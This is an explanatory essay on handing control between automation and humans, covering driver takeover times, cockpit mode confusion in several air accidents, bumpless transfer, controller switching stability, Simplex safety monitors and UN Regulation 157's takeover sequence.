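Takeover time can also depend on the time budget. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 s on average with a 5 s budget and 2.89 s with a 7 s budget, so they responded about 0.8 s later when they had 2 s more. Huang and Pitts found almost no such effect when they raised the budget from 4 to 7 s. A prediction based on one budget may therefore be wrong for another.

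Adaptation is also limited by how early the car detects a hazard. If it detects an obstacle 7 s ahead, it can't give a slow driver 8 s unless it slows down. When a transition is known well in advance, the car can warn every driver early. Eriksson makes this point about roadworks and merging lanes that are already in navigation data, and sees no benefit in short warnings there. Predicting that a driver will be slow is most useful before any hazard appears, when the car can reduce its speed or prompt her to put her phone away.

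Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, propose setting the time budget from past takeovers instead of from a general model. The system looks for earlier cases with a similar driver, task and traffic, picks the one that went best, and reuses its budget. If the new takeover goes badly, the system corrects the budget by the difference between the two takeover times. For example, if the earlier driver took 2.5 s with a 7 s budget and the new one takes 4 s, the corrected budget is 8.5 s.

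Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating the method, and two of its rules look risky. The first picks the case that went best, which favours unusually quick drivers, although the time budget should protect slow ones. The second sets the budget at 4 s if the system finds no similar case. Under the lognormal distribution above, about 17% of drivers would take longer than that, and the share would probably be higher in practice because the rule applies to unfamiliar situations.

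## Confusion about which mode is active

Someone who takes over quickly can still do the wrong thing if they are mistaken about which mode the automation is in or what that mode will do. This mode confusion often leads to automation surprises, with or without a handover.

### How it arises

Mode confusion can begin with a control that does different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an Airbus that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. In the aircraft's open descent mode, the engines go to idle and the automation holds the airspeed by descending, ignoring any altitude limits in the flight plan. Pilots could select this mode by dialling in a lower altitude and then pulling the knob. But when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, dialling in a lower one was enough.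 According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot did not realise the aircraft was this close, so he did not expect the mode to change. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

Automation can also change mode without a command. In a Boeing 737-300, pilots can set a fixed rate of climb. If that rate is too high for a safe airspeed, the autopilot switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. A pilot who misses the switch will still expect the rate they set.

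The display may not make clear what a mode will do. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots enter either a descent angle or a rate of descent in the same window. An angle of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as a rate of 2,500 feet per minute, so the pilot has to check which mode the window is in. At 140 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but set the rate instead could descend about four times as fast as intended.

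In a word processor, a mode error is an action, such as typing a command in the wrong mode. When a machine acts by itself for long periods, a person who is confused about its mode can also cause harm by doing nothing, because they are waiting for the machine to do something it does not do in that mode.

### How well pilots knew their automation

Sarter and Woods studied pilots' understanding of the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. When asked for examples, pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. The shares among all the airline's pilots may be lower, since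 only 15% replied and those who had experienced surprises had more reason to reply.

The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft in a simulator. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how the modes worked together. Some could describe what the automation did in a normal take-off but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

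An experiment then tested 20 airline pilots, 14 with experience of the aircraft and six who were finishing their training on it. Each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which included situations that the earlier studies had shown to be difficult. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Other tasks defeated most of them:

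- Before take-off, the researchers asked how to abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot switches it off. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary.
- Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio signals. They might need to do this quickly to avoid another aircraft.
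- When the signal that guides the descent failed, its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Experience made a large difference in only three of the tasks. Some pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge and made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this."

The experiment shows that qualified pilots can have serious gaps in their understanding, but not how often these gaps cause trouble. It used situations chosen for their difficulty, and several results come from what pilots said they would do. In ordinary flights, pilots could often avoid the problem by switching to a simpler mode.

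### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

In normal operation, the A330's computers prevent the pilots from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Without consistent airspeed readings, the computers switched from their "normal law" for interpreting the pilots' inputs to an "alternate law" that lacks this protection. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying.

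| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying said that he had the controls. |
| 0:00 to 0:11 | The aircraft rolled to the right. He corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly twice, and the other pilot said they had lost the speeds. |
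| 0:31 | The airspeed on the left display became valid again. The aircraft had lost about 50 knots and was climbing near 37,000 feet. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1:32 | The other pilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately. |
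| 1:37 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and within seconds the stall warning stopped. |
| 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounded. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hit the sea with its nose still 16 degrees up. |

The crew never identified the stall. The pilot not flying had read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thought the pilot flying might not have understood what it meant. If he still believed that the aircraft could not stall, the stall warning would have made no sense to him.

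The flight director, a set of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose, also gave him misleading guidance. The bars disappeared and came back several times. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they came back in a different mode, which guided the aircraft to climb at 1,400 feet per minute instead of holding its altitude. A label showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. BEA considered it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars.

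The stall warning also became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, so the warning returned when the pilot did the right thing. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

### Startle, training, displays and crew cooperation

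BEA attributed the pilot's abrupt first inputs partly to startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and unexpected. His display had also falsely shown a loss of about 300 feet of altitude, which he may have been trying to regain. Startle does not easily explain why he kept the nose up. BEA suggested several possible reasons, including that the roll occupied his attention or that he was acting on an earlier wish to climb.

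*Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a similar reaction on an Airbus A340 two years later. When an overspeed warning sounded, a pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the stick back for six seconds, and later did not remember doing so. Startle can cause a trained pilot to make a large wrong input, but Flight 447's climb lasted much longer than six seconds.

Training had not prepared the pilots for the situation. All three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but that exercise did not produce the stream of failure messages they saw over the Atlantic. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure, or manual flying, at high altitude. They had done their stall exercises at low altitude and knew the warning was coming. They had never learned these skills, so their case differs from the skill decay that Bainbridge described.

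BEA also criticised the displays. The computers had detected that the measured airspeeds disagreed, but they did not display a message about it to the crew. The screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot flying worry about going too fast. The stall warning was only a sound, and another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

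Cooperation between the two co-pilots broke down. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but did not give an altitude or angle to aim for, and soon went back to diagnosing the failure. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick. The captain had left without clearly telling both men who was in charge, but BEA did not think a better briefing would have changed what followed.

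BEA did not rank these factors, so their relative importance is open to dispute. The strongest evidence for emphasising the pilots' actions comes from earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings. Those crews did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant, but they stayed close to their planned flight path. Poor training and displays were therefore not enough to cause a crash without the sustained nose-up input.

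But the same incidents also showed that crews were not using the procedure that the manufacturer and regulators relied on. Over many flights, it was foreseeable that some pilot would react badly, and the system had little protection against that.

Startle probably best explains the first few seconds of the accident, while training and displays better explain why the crew let the stall continue for more than three minutes. The captain's behaviour supports this, because he was out of the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected but did not recognise the stall either. This is only weak evidence about training, though, since he had missed the start of the problem and the stall warning kept stopping and starting.

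### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 were relying on an automatic speed control that was not active, whereas the crew of Flight 447 had known that their autopilot was disconnected. The Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

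The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel, the automation started a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. The NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. *Operational Factors*, the NTSB's slides on the accident, adds that the pilot flying had not called out the earlier change when he selected the new autopilot mode.

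In Sarter and Woods's aborted take-off, the danger was that the autothrottle would push the levers forward when the pilot wanted them back. On Flight 214, the autothrottle left the levers at idle when the crew expected it to add power.

Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed and to abort the landing, but argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain a safe speed even after going into HOLD. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the NTSB included the crew's errors in the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor, along with inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. An attentive crew would have seen the speed fall, but a crew that believes the autothrottle is controlling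 the speed has less reason to check it.

### Searching for mode confusion before an accident

Designers can use a computer to search for possible mode confusion. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposes describing both the system and a user's beliefs about it as state machines, which are lists of states with rules for how events move the machine from one state to another. The computer then runs both machines through every possible sequence of events, an exhaustive search called model checking, and reports any sequence after which the two no longer match.

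A hypothetical car has three modes. In Manual, the driver does everything. In Assisted (Level 2), she has to watch the road. In Automated (Level 3), which works only in slow traffic, she may read. One button changes the mode, and braking always returns the car to Manual. The table shows the mode that follows each event.

| Current mode | She presses the button | Traffic speeds up | She brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
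| Manual | Assisted | Manual | Manual |
| Assisted | Automated | Assisted | Manual |
| Automated | Assisted | Assisted | Manual |

The driver's mental model is the same except for one entry. She does not know that the car leaves Automated when traffic speeds up, and the only sign is an icon that changes colour. With the car's actual mode written first and her belief second, the search finds this sequence:

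(Manual, Manual) → press → (Assisted, Assisted) → press → (Automated, Automated) → traffic speeds up → (Assisted, Automated).

She is now reading in a car that needs her to watch the road. If she presses the button to go back to Assisted, the car instead enters Automated, giving (Automated, Assisted). This mismatch is less dangerous, because she is monitoring a car that does not need monitoring. The search continues until no new pairs turn up. Of the nine possible pairs, the car and driver can reach five, and in two of those they disagree.

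The designer can test remedies in the same way. If a clear takeover request accompanies the mode change, and the driver always notices it, her belief changes too and only the three matching pairs remain. Giving each mode its own button would not prevent the dangerous pair, because that pair arises when traffic speeds up, not when she presses anything.

Rushby applies the method to a surprise from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot level off at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode, which also disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and because altitude capture was now disarmed, the aircraft kept climbing. As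 it passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although it had armed and then disarmed itself. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it could have been in the path of other traffic.

Rushby assumes a pilot who believes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. The pilot's belief matches the autopilot as long as

pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed OR autopilot is levelling off).

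Under Rushby's rules, three events are enough to break this condition: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a new climb mode. The model has 16 combinations of settings and beliefs, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. Rushby wrote the model to explain the method and did not check it against the real autopilot.

Test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events, while a model checker can cover every sequence in a simplified model. But it can find only mismatches between the system's behavior and the beliefs that somebody has written down, and it does not show how often those mismatches would occur. It also does not represent a person too overwhelmed to have a definite belief, as Flight 447's pilots seem to have been at times.

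In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) searched for ambiguities in the specification of a driving system. They found three that could make two systems built to the same specification behave differently in 23 transitions. In 52 transitions, the interface did not properly communicate the system's internal state to the driver. These are possible causes of confusion, some of which drivers might never encounter.

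### Drivers who treat assistance as automation

Many drivers seem to confuse Level 2 systems with more capable ones. In a 2019 survey, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without describing the systems. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. A name can therefore mislead people, though owners also learn from using the car.

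In the institute's 2022 survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three systems require the driver to keep supervising.

The 2022 result is not direct evidence of mode confusion, because some of these drivers may have believed that they did not need to watch the road, while others may have known that they did and taken the risk. A clearer mode display would help the first group but probably not the second. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by pausing a simulator at random moments and asking drivers which mode was active and whether they had to watch the road.

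## How the switch itself can destabilise a machine

A transfer of control can cause harm even when nobody is confused about the mode and both controllers work well on their own. A controller here is any program or person that turns measurements into commands. The outgoing controller is often applying a steady correction, and if the incoming one starts without it, the machine lurches.

### The jump in command

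The proportional-integral (PI) controller is one of the simplest that can cause this problem, and one of the most common. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers were of this kind. The command is

u = kₚ e + kᵢ ∫ e dt,

where e is the error (the target minus the measured value) and kₚ and kᵢ are constants that engineers choose. The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term adds up past errors. Once the machine has settled at its target, e is zero and the integral term supplies the whole command.

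In Åström and Murray's model of a car with cruise control, for example, holding 20 m/s (72 km/h) takes about 17% throttle on a level road, and the model implies about 69% on a 4-degree climb. Suppose that the car is holding this speed on the climb when it switches to an identical cruise controller whose integral term starts at zero. The throttle drops from 69% to nothing. With gains of kₚ = 0.2 and kᵢ = 0.02, the car loses about 2.3 m/s before the new controller builds up enough throttle to stop the slowdown.

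Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by making the incoming controller match the outgoing one's command. For a PI controller, engineers set the integral term at the moment of the switch to

integral term = outgoing command − kₚ e.

More complicated controllers have more internal values to set. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes turbines that switch between producing as much power as possible and producing a requested amount. At each switch, the software sets the incoming controller's internal values so that the inputs and outputs it would recently have had match the real ones as closely as possible. In *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015), which concerns small electricity networks, the new controller first follows the old one's signal, and the switch happens only once the two signals are similar.

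The method can also work while the machine is still changing state. In an experiment in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019), the control signal stayed smooth during switches between a PI controller and another type of controller, both at rest and during a transient.

Sometimes a sudden switch is better than a smooth one. A car making an emergency stop needs a sudden change of command, because at 20 m/s, building up the braking gradually over one second adds about 10 m to the stopping distance.

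### Windup

Windup occurs when the integral term keeps growing even though the command can't have any further effect. Suppose the same car meets a hill so steep that it stays 2 m/s below its set speed at full throttle. Every second adds 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 to the integral term, so after 30 seconds it has grown by 1.2, more than the throttle's whole range. When the road levels out, the throttle stays fully open until the car is about 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) above its set speed. Without windup, the throttle would have begun to close as soon as the car gained speed.

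A controller running on standby can wind up too. If a driver chooses to travel 2 m/s below the set speed for a minute, the integral term of a cruise controller in the background grows by 2.4. If she then switched the controller on, the car would surge.

A common remedy feeds the actual command back into the integral term:

rate of change of integral term = kᵢ e + (actual command − u) ÷ T.

While the controller is in charge and within its limits, the actual command equals u and the added part is zero. Otherwise, the added part pulls u towards the actual command, and a smaller T makes it do so faster. With T = 1 second, the standby controller's command settles 0.04 away from the driver's instead of drifting ever further. The course notes *PID Control with Anti-Reset-Windup* use one such tracking signal both to prevent windup and to smooth the switch.

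### When the incoming controller is a person

Engineers can set the integral term in a program, but they can't do the equivalent for a person. If an autopilot is holding the control wheel to one side and then disconnects, the pilot has to supply the same force at once, possibly without knowing that the autopilot was supplying any. Such a force built up in 1985 on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power.

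NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight recorder to reconstruct the minutes before the fall. The failed engine was the outer one on the right, so the uneven thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder and used only the wing panels that roll the aircraft.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
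|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43, the wheel turned another 16 degrees while the bank changed by only about one degree. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check its position. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The aircraft was also slowing, so it needed more and more correction. By the end, level flight required more than the autopilot could apply, according to the NTSB findings reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*.

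The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose and regain speed. Within four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, which removed the remaining correction. Ten seconds after the disconnection, the wheel was turned 59 degrees to the right, the same direction as the roll. The aircraft had entered cloud, and the NTSB concluded that the captain had become disoriented and had probably made the situation worse. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after forces of up to 5 g had torn off parts of the tail. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

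The aircraft was already rolling before the autopilot released the wheel. By then the autopilot had been at its limit for 67 seconds and the bank had reached 64 degrees. More than three minutes had passed since the engine first failed to respond, and the instruments had shown the bank clearly for the last part of that time. If the captain had disconnected the autopilot at 10:13:43, he would have felt the same pull to the right, but the aircraft would have been nearly level. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

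Boeing's training manual already described a way to avoid the release. After an engine failure, the pilot was to adjust the rudder trim until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot while holding the controls firmly. The rudder trim stays where the pilot sets it, so the correction remains after the autopilot disconnects. This is in effect a bumpless transfer done by hand, but it depends on the pilot remembering to do it during an emergency.

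### American Eagle 4184

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. It had been circling on autopilot for more than half an hour, waiting to land at Chicago. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), freezing drizzle built up a ridge of ice on the wings, behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the front edge.

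The ATR 72's ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, had no hydraulic power. Cables and rods linked them to the pilots' control wheels, so the force on the wheel depended on how the air pressed on the panels. Normally the air pushes a deflected aileron back towards neutral. If the airflow separates from the wing in front of the aileron, the force can reverse and pull it further from neutral.

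The crew had partly extended the flaps, which let the aircraft fly with its nose lower. During a descent they retracted the flaps because of a speed warning, and the autopilot raised the nose to keep the chosen rate of descent. At the steeper angle, the airflow separated behind the ice ridge on the right wing and the force on the aileron reversed. The ailerons moved faster than 3.6 degrees per second, which made the autopilot disconnect, as designed. Within a quarter of a second the ailerons had moved almost to their limit, and the aircraft rolled to 77 degrees.

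The pilots began to level the wings, but the nose came up and the force reversed again. This time the aircraft rolled through about one and a quarter turns. It hit the ground less than half a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

When the force on the wheel first reversed, the crew would have had to apply about 60 pounds (27 kg) to hold the wings level. That was within the legal limit for a temporary load, but the NTSB concluded that its sudden and repeated onset, without warning or training, had most likely prevented the crew from recovering in time. Unlike a test pilot who expects the load, a pilot with no hands on the wheel first has to work out which way to push.

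The Flight 4184 accident only partly resembles Flight 006. Ice built up gradually while the autopilot flew, but the flight recorder does not show the autopilot holding a steadily growing correction. The force on the ailerons reversed suddenly and overpowered the autopilot. An alarm that monitored the autopilot's correction might have given a minute's warning on Flight 006 but probably almost none on Flight 4184. Keeping the autopilot engaged would not have helped either, because it was too weak to stop the ailerons. A warning would have had to rely on detecting the ice or measuring the airflow, and the aircraft's stall warning did not activate before the ailerons moved.

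The NTSB put much of the blame on the manufacturer, ATR, for not giving operators adequate information about effects of freezing precipitation that it already knew of, and on the French regulator for supervising ATR poorly. France's BEA disagreed. FAA's *BEA findings* (2022), a page from the US aviation regulator, reproduces the BEA's view that crews had been warned that the autopilot could disconnect and the aircraft could roll in such icing. The BEA held that the crew's failure to leave the icing led directly to the accident.

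The NTSB has the better case about the handover itself. It found that ATR's earlier warnings of "roll axis anomalies" were vague, and that the crew had no reliable way to tell freezing drizzle from the icing they were allowed to fly in. But the BEA is also right that leaving the icing would have prevented the accident. Both arguments are reasons to act before the autopilot disconnects, since the crew had almost no time afterwards.

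### Switching back and forth

Repeated switching can make a machine unstable even if every switch is smooth and each controller is stable on its own. Imagine a machine with two errors, p and q, both of which should be zero. At each step, controller A replaces p with 2q and sets q to zero. Controller B replaces q with 2p and sets p to zero. Either controller, left alone, removes every error within two steps. If they alternate, the error doubles at each step:

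| Step | Controller | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 16 |

Each controller temporarily increases the errors before reducing them, and the switch always comes before the reduction. If each controller kept control for two steps, the errors would disappear. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews the general result that switching between stable systems can cause instability, but the combination stays stable if the switches are far enough apart. The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time.

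To calculate a safe dwell time, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a number that works like energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. As *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) sets out, each controller can have its own. Suppose that the energy V decays at a rate of at least λ while a controller is in charge. At a switch the machine's state stays the same, but the new controller's function may assign it a higher energy, by a factor of at most μ. After a wait of τ seconds and one switch,

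new V ≤ μ e^(−λτ) × old V.

The energy is certain to shrink from one switch to the next if μ e^(−λτ) is below 1, which means that

τ > ln(μ) ÷ λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the dwell time must exceed 1.386 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8 s. If the controllers switch every 4 seconds, the energy falls to at most 54% of its previous value each time, and after five switches it is below 5% of its initial value. If they switch every 2 seconds, the upper bound on the energy grows by 47% each time, or almost sevenfold over five switches. The energy itself may not grow, because the dwell-time condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

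A machine may sometimes need two switches in quick succession, which average dwell time allows. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes it as a reserve of a fixed number of fast switches, after which only one is allowed per period. The bound ln(μ) ÷ λ is also sufficient for the average. A shorter dwell time that engineers have proved safe between every pair of switches by some other method may be unsafe as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example.

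These results matter for a car near the edge of its operational design domain, which might pass control back and forth as conditions fluctuate. Designers can set a stricter limit for switching the automation on, and can also make it wait before it takes control again. This wait should not delay a switch that prevents a crash, so designers have reason to apply it only to the return to normal operation. The calculation is also hard to apply to people, because nobody has a reliable value of λ for a driver who has just stopped using a phone.

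### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture uses a switch to make a machine safer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine but has no guarantee of safety;
- a simple safe controller;
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

Engineers originally used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update software while a machine was running. It is now one of the main forms of runtime assurance, the practice of checking a system's safety while it operates instead of proving it all beforehand. *GURU* (2026) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites applications in flight control and spacecraft.

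*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller, unlike the main one, only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, by means simple enough to verify. A program that can only brake in a straight line is much easier to check than one that can drive across a city.

The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose that a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the safe controller brakes at 4 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 s after the monitor decides. The distance needed is

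speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 m.

The main controller may continue if the car is 61 m away, but at 59 m it is too late to guarantee a stop. At 30 m/s the limit rises to 127.5 m because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A real monitor needs a larger margin. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 62 m to be sure it doesn't miss the limit. The main controller may also do something harmful before the brakes take effect. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, the car reaches 21 m/s and needs about 65 m in total. Monitors can account for this with reachability analysis, which calculates every state the machine could reach in the next few moments. The monitor switches if the safe controller could not recover from even one of them.

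The same formula shows the advantage of using a machine as the backup. If a driver had to brake instead, a takeover time of 2.5 s would increase the distance needed from 60 to 100 m. A slow driver who took 8 s would need 210 m.

### Learned controllers

Engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network will always give safe commands, so Simplex is an attractive way to use one. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which a neural network is the main controller and a verified baseline controller takes over when the decision module can no longer guarantee safety. A distributed version gives each machine in a group its own safeguard. The group's safety then depends on how these safeguards interact, so a vehicle must not stop where another vehicle's safeguard needs clear space, even if the stop would be safe for the first vehicle alone.

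*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) discusses versions of Simplex for controllers whose inner workings are unknown. A monitor for such a controller can test each proposed command before the machine carries it out. If the backup could still bring the machine to safety from the resulting state, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. The check has to finish within one control cycle, which limits how far ahead the monitor can predict.

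*GURU* extends the pattern from a single control loop to a hierarchy of learned agents. A rules engine acts as the monitor, and the backups are verified programs such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. The rules engine can stop an agent from issuing a command that breaks a rule, but like any monitor, it can't catch a danger its rules don't cover.

The monitor also depends on what the car perceives. If the cameras miss the obstacle, the monitor never starts the 60 m calculation, no matter how well engineers have verified the brakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception, with a learned system and a safety-oriented one working together. It favours different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of the same network would share its weaknesses.

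### Needless switches and wrong assumptions

A cautious monitor takes control away when nothing is wrong. Suppose engineers allow for a wet road on which the car can brake at only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor must then switch to the backup at about 77 m. On a dry road where the car can brake at 6 m/s², it could stop within about 43 m, so if the main controller were set to start braking gently at 70 m, the monitor would hand control to the backup every time. Each needless switch makes the car brake harder than passengers expect and creates some risk of a rear-end collision.

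Designers can reduce needless switches by letting the controllers share information. Neural Simplex does this, according to *Synergistic Simplex*, by passing limited information from the safe controller to the complex one. Designers can also have the monitor estimate how slippery the road is instead of always assuming the worst case, but if the estimate is wrong, the monitor may switch too late.

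The guarantee holds only under the assumptions that engineers used to verify the backup. If the monitor assumes braking of 4 m/s² and the road allows only 3, the car switches at 60 m, uses 10 m during the delay and has 50 m left to brake. It hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 50) = 10 m/s,

or 36 km/h. Every component has worked as specified. The assumption is also most likely to fail in abnormal conditions, such as ice or a damaged brake, which are the conditions in which the machine most needs its backup.

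The choice of what to verify matters as much as the numbers. A proof that the car will stop before a stationary obstacle does not cover a pedestrian who steps out at 30 m, or a lorry behind that can't brake as hard. Stopping may also be the wrong response, for instance on a railway crossing.

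## What the system does when nobody takes over

A Level 3 car needs a planned response for when the driver ignores its takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed legal requirements for this response. It covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

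The car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, in any of these cases:

- A planned event is coming, such as the motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
- The car detects an unplanned event that it cannot handle, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
- The system detects a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation.
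- The driver unbuckles her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.
- The driver seems unavailable. The car needs two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, from the last 30 seconds. Without them it must warn her at once, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue the request.

The sequence then runs as follows.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
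|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving and may slow down. |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a vibration or similar physical cue. |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s². |
| Standstill | Switches the automation off and leaves the hazard lights on. The car cannot move again without manual input, and the driver must restart it before she can use the automation again. |

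The driver can interrupt the sequence at any point before the car stops. Gripping the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that she is attentive, for instance that she is looking at the road. When the automation switches off, it must not drop into a lesser assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. This rules out one source of mode confusion, in which a driver has taken over but believes the car is still helping.

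A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 m in 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore issue the takeover request at least 524 m before a planned event. At 60 km/h the distance is about 200 m.

Unplanned events may leave less time. If the car detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead at 130 km/h, it will reach it in under six seconds unless it slows down. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself, from any speed at which it operates. In this example, braking immediately at about 3.3 m/s² would be enough. The driver's takeover time then matters much less, provided the car recognises that the lane is blocked.

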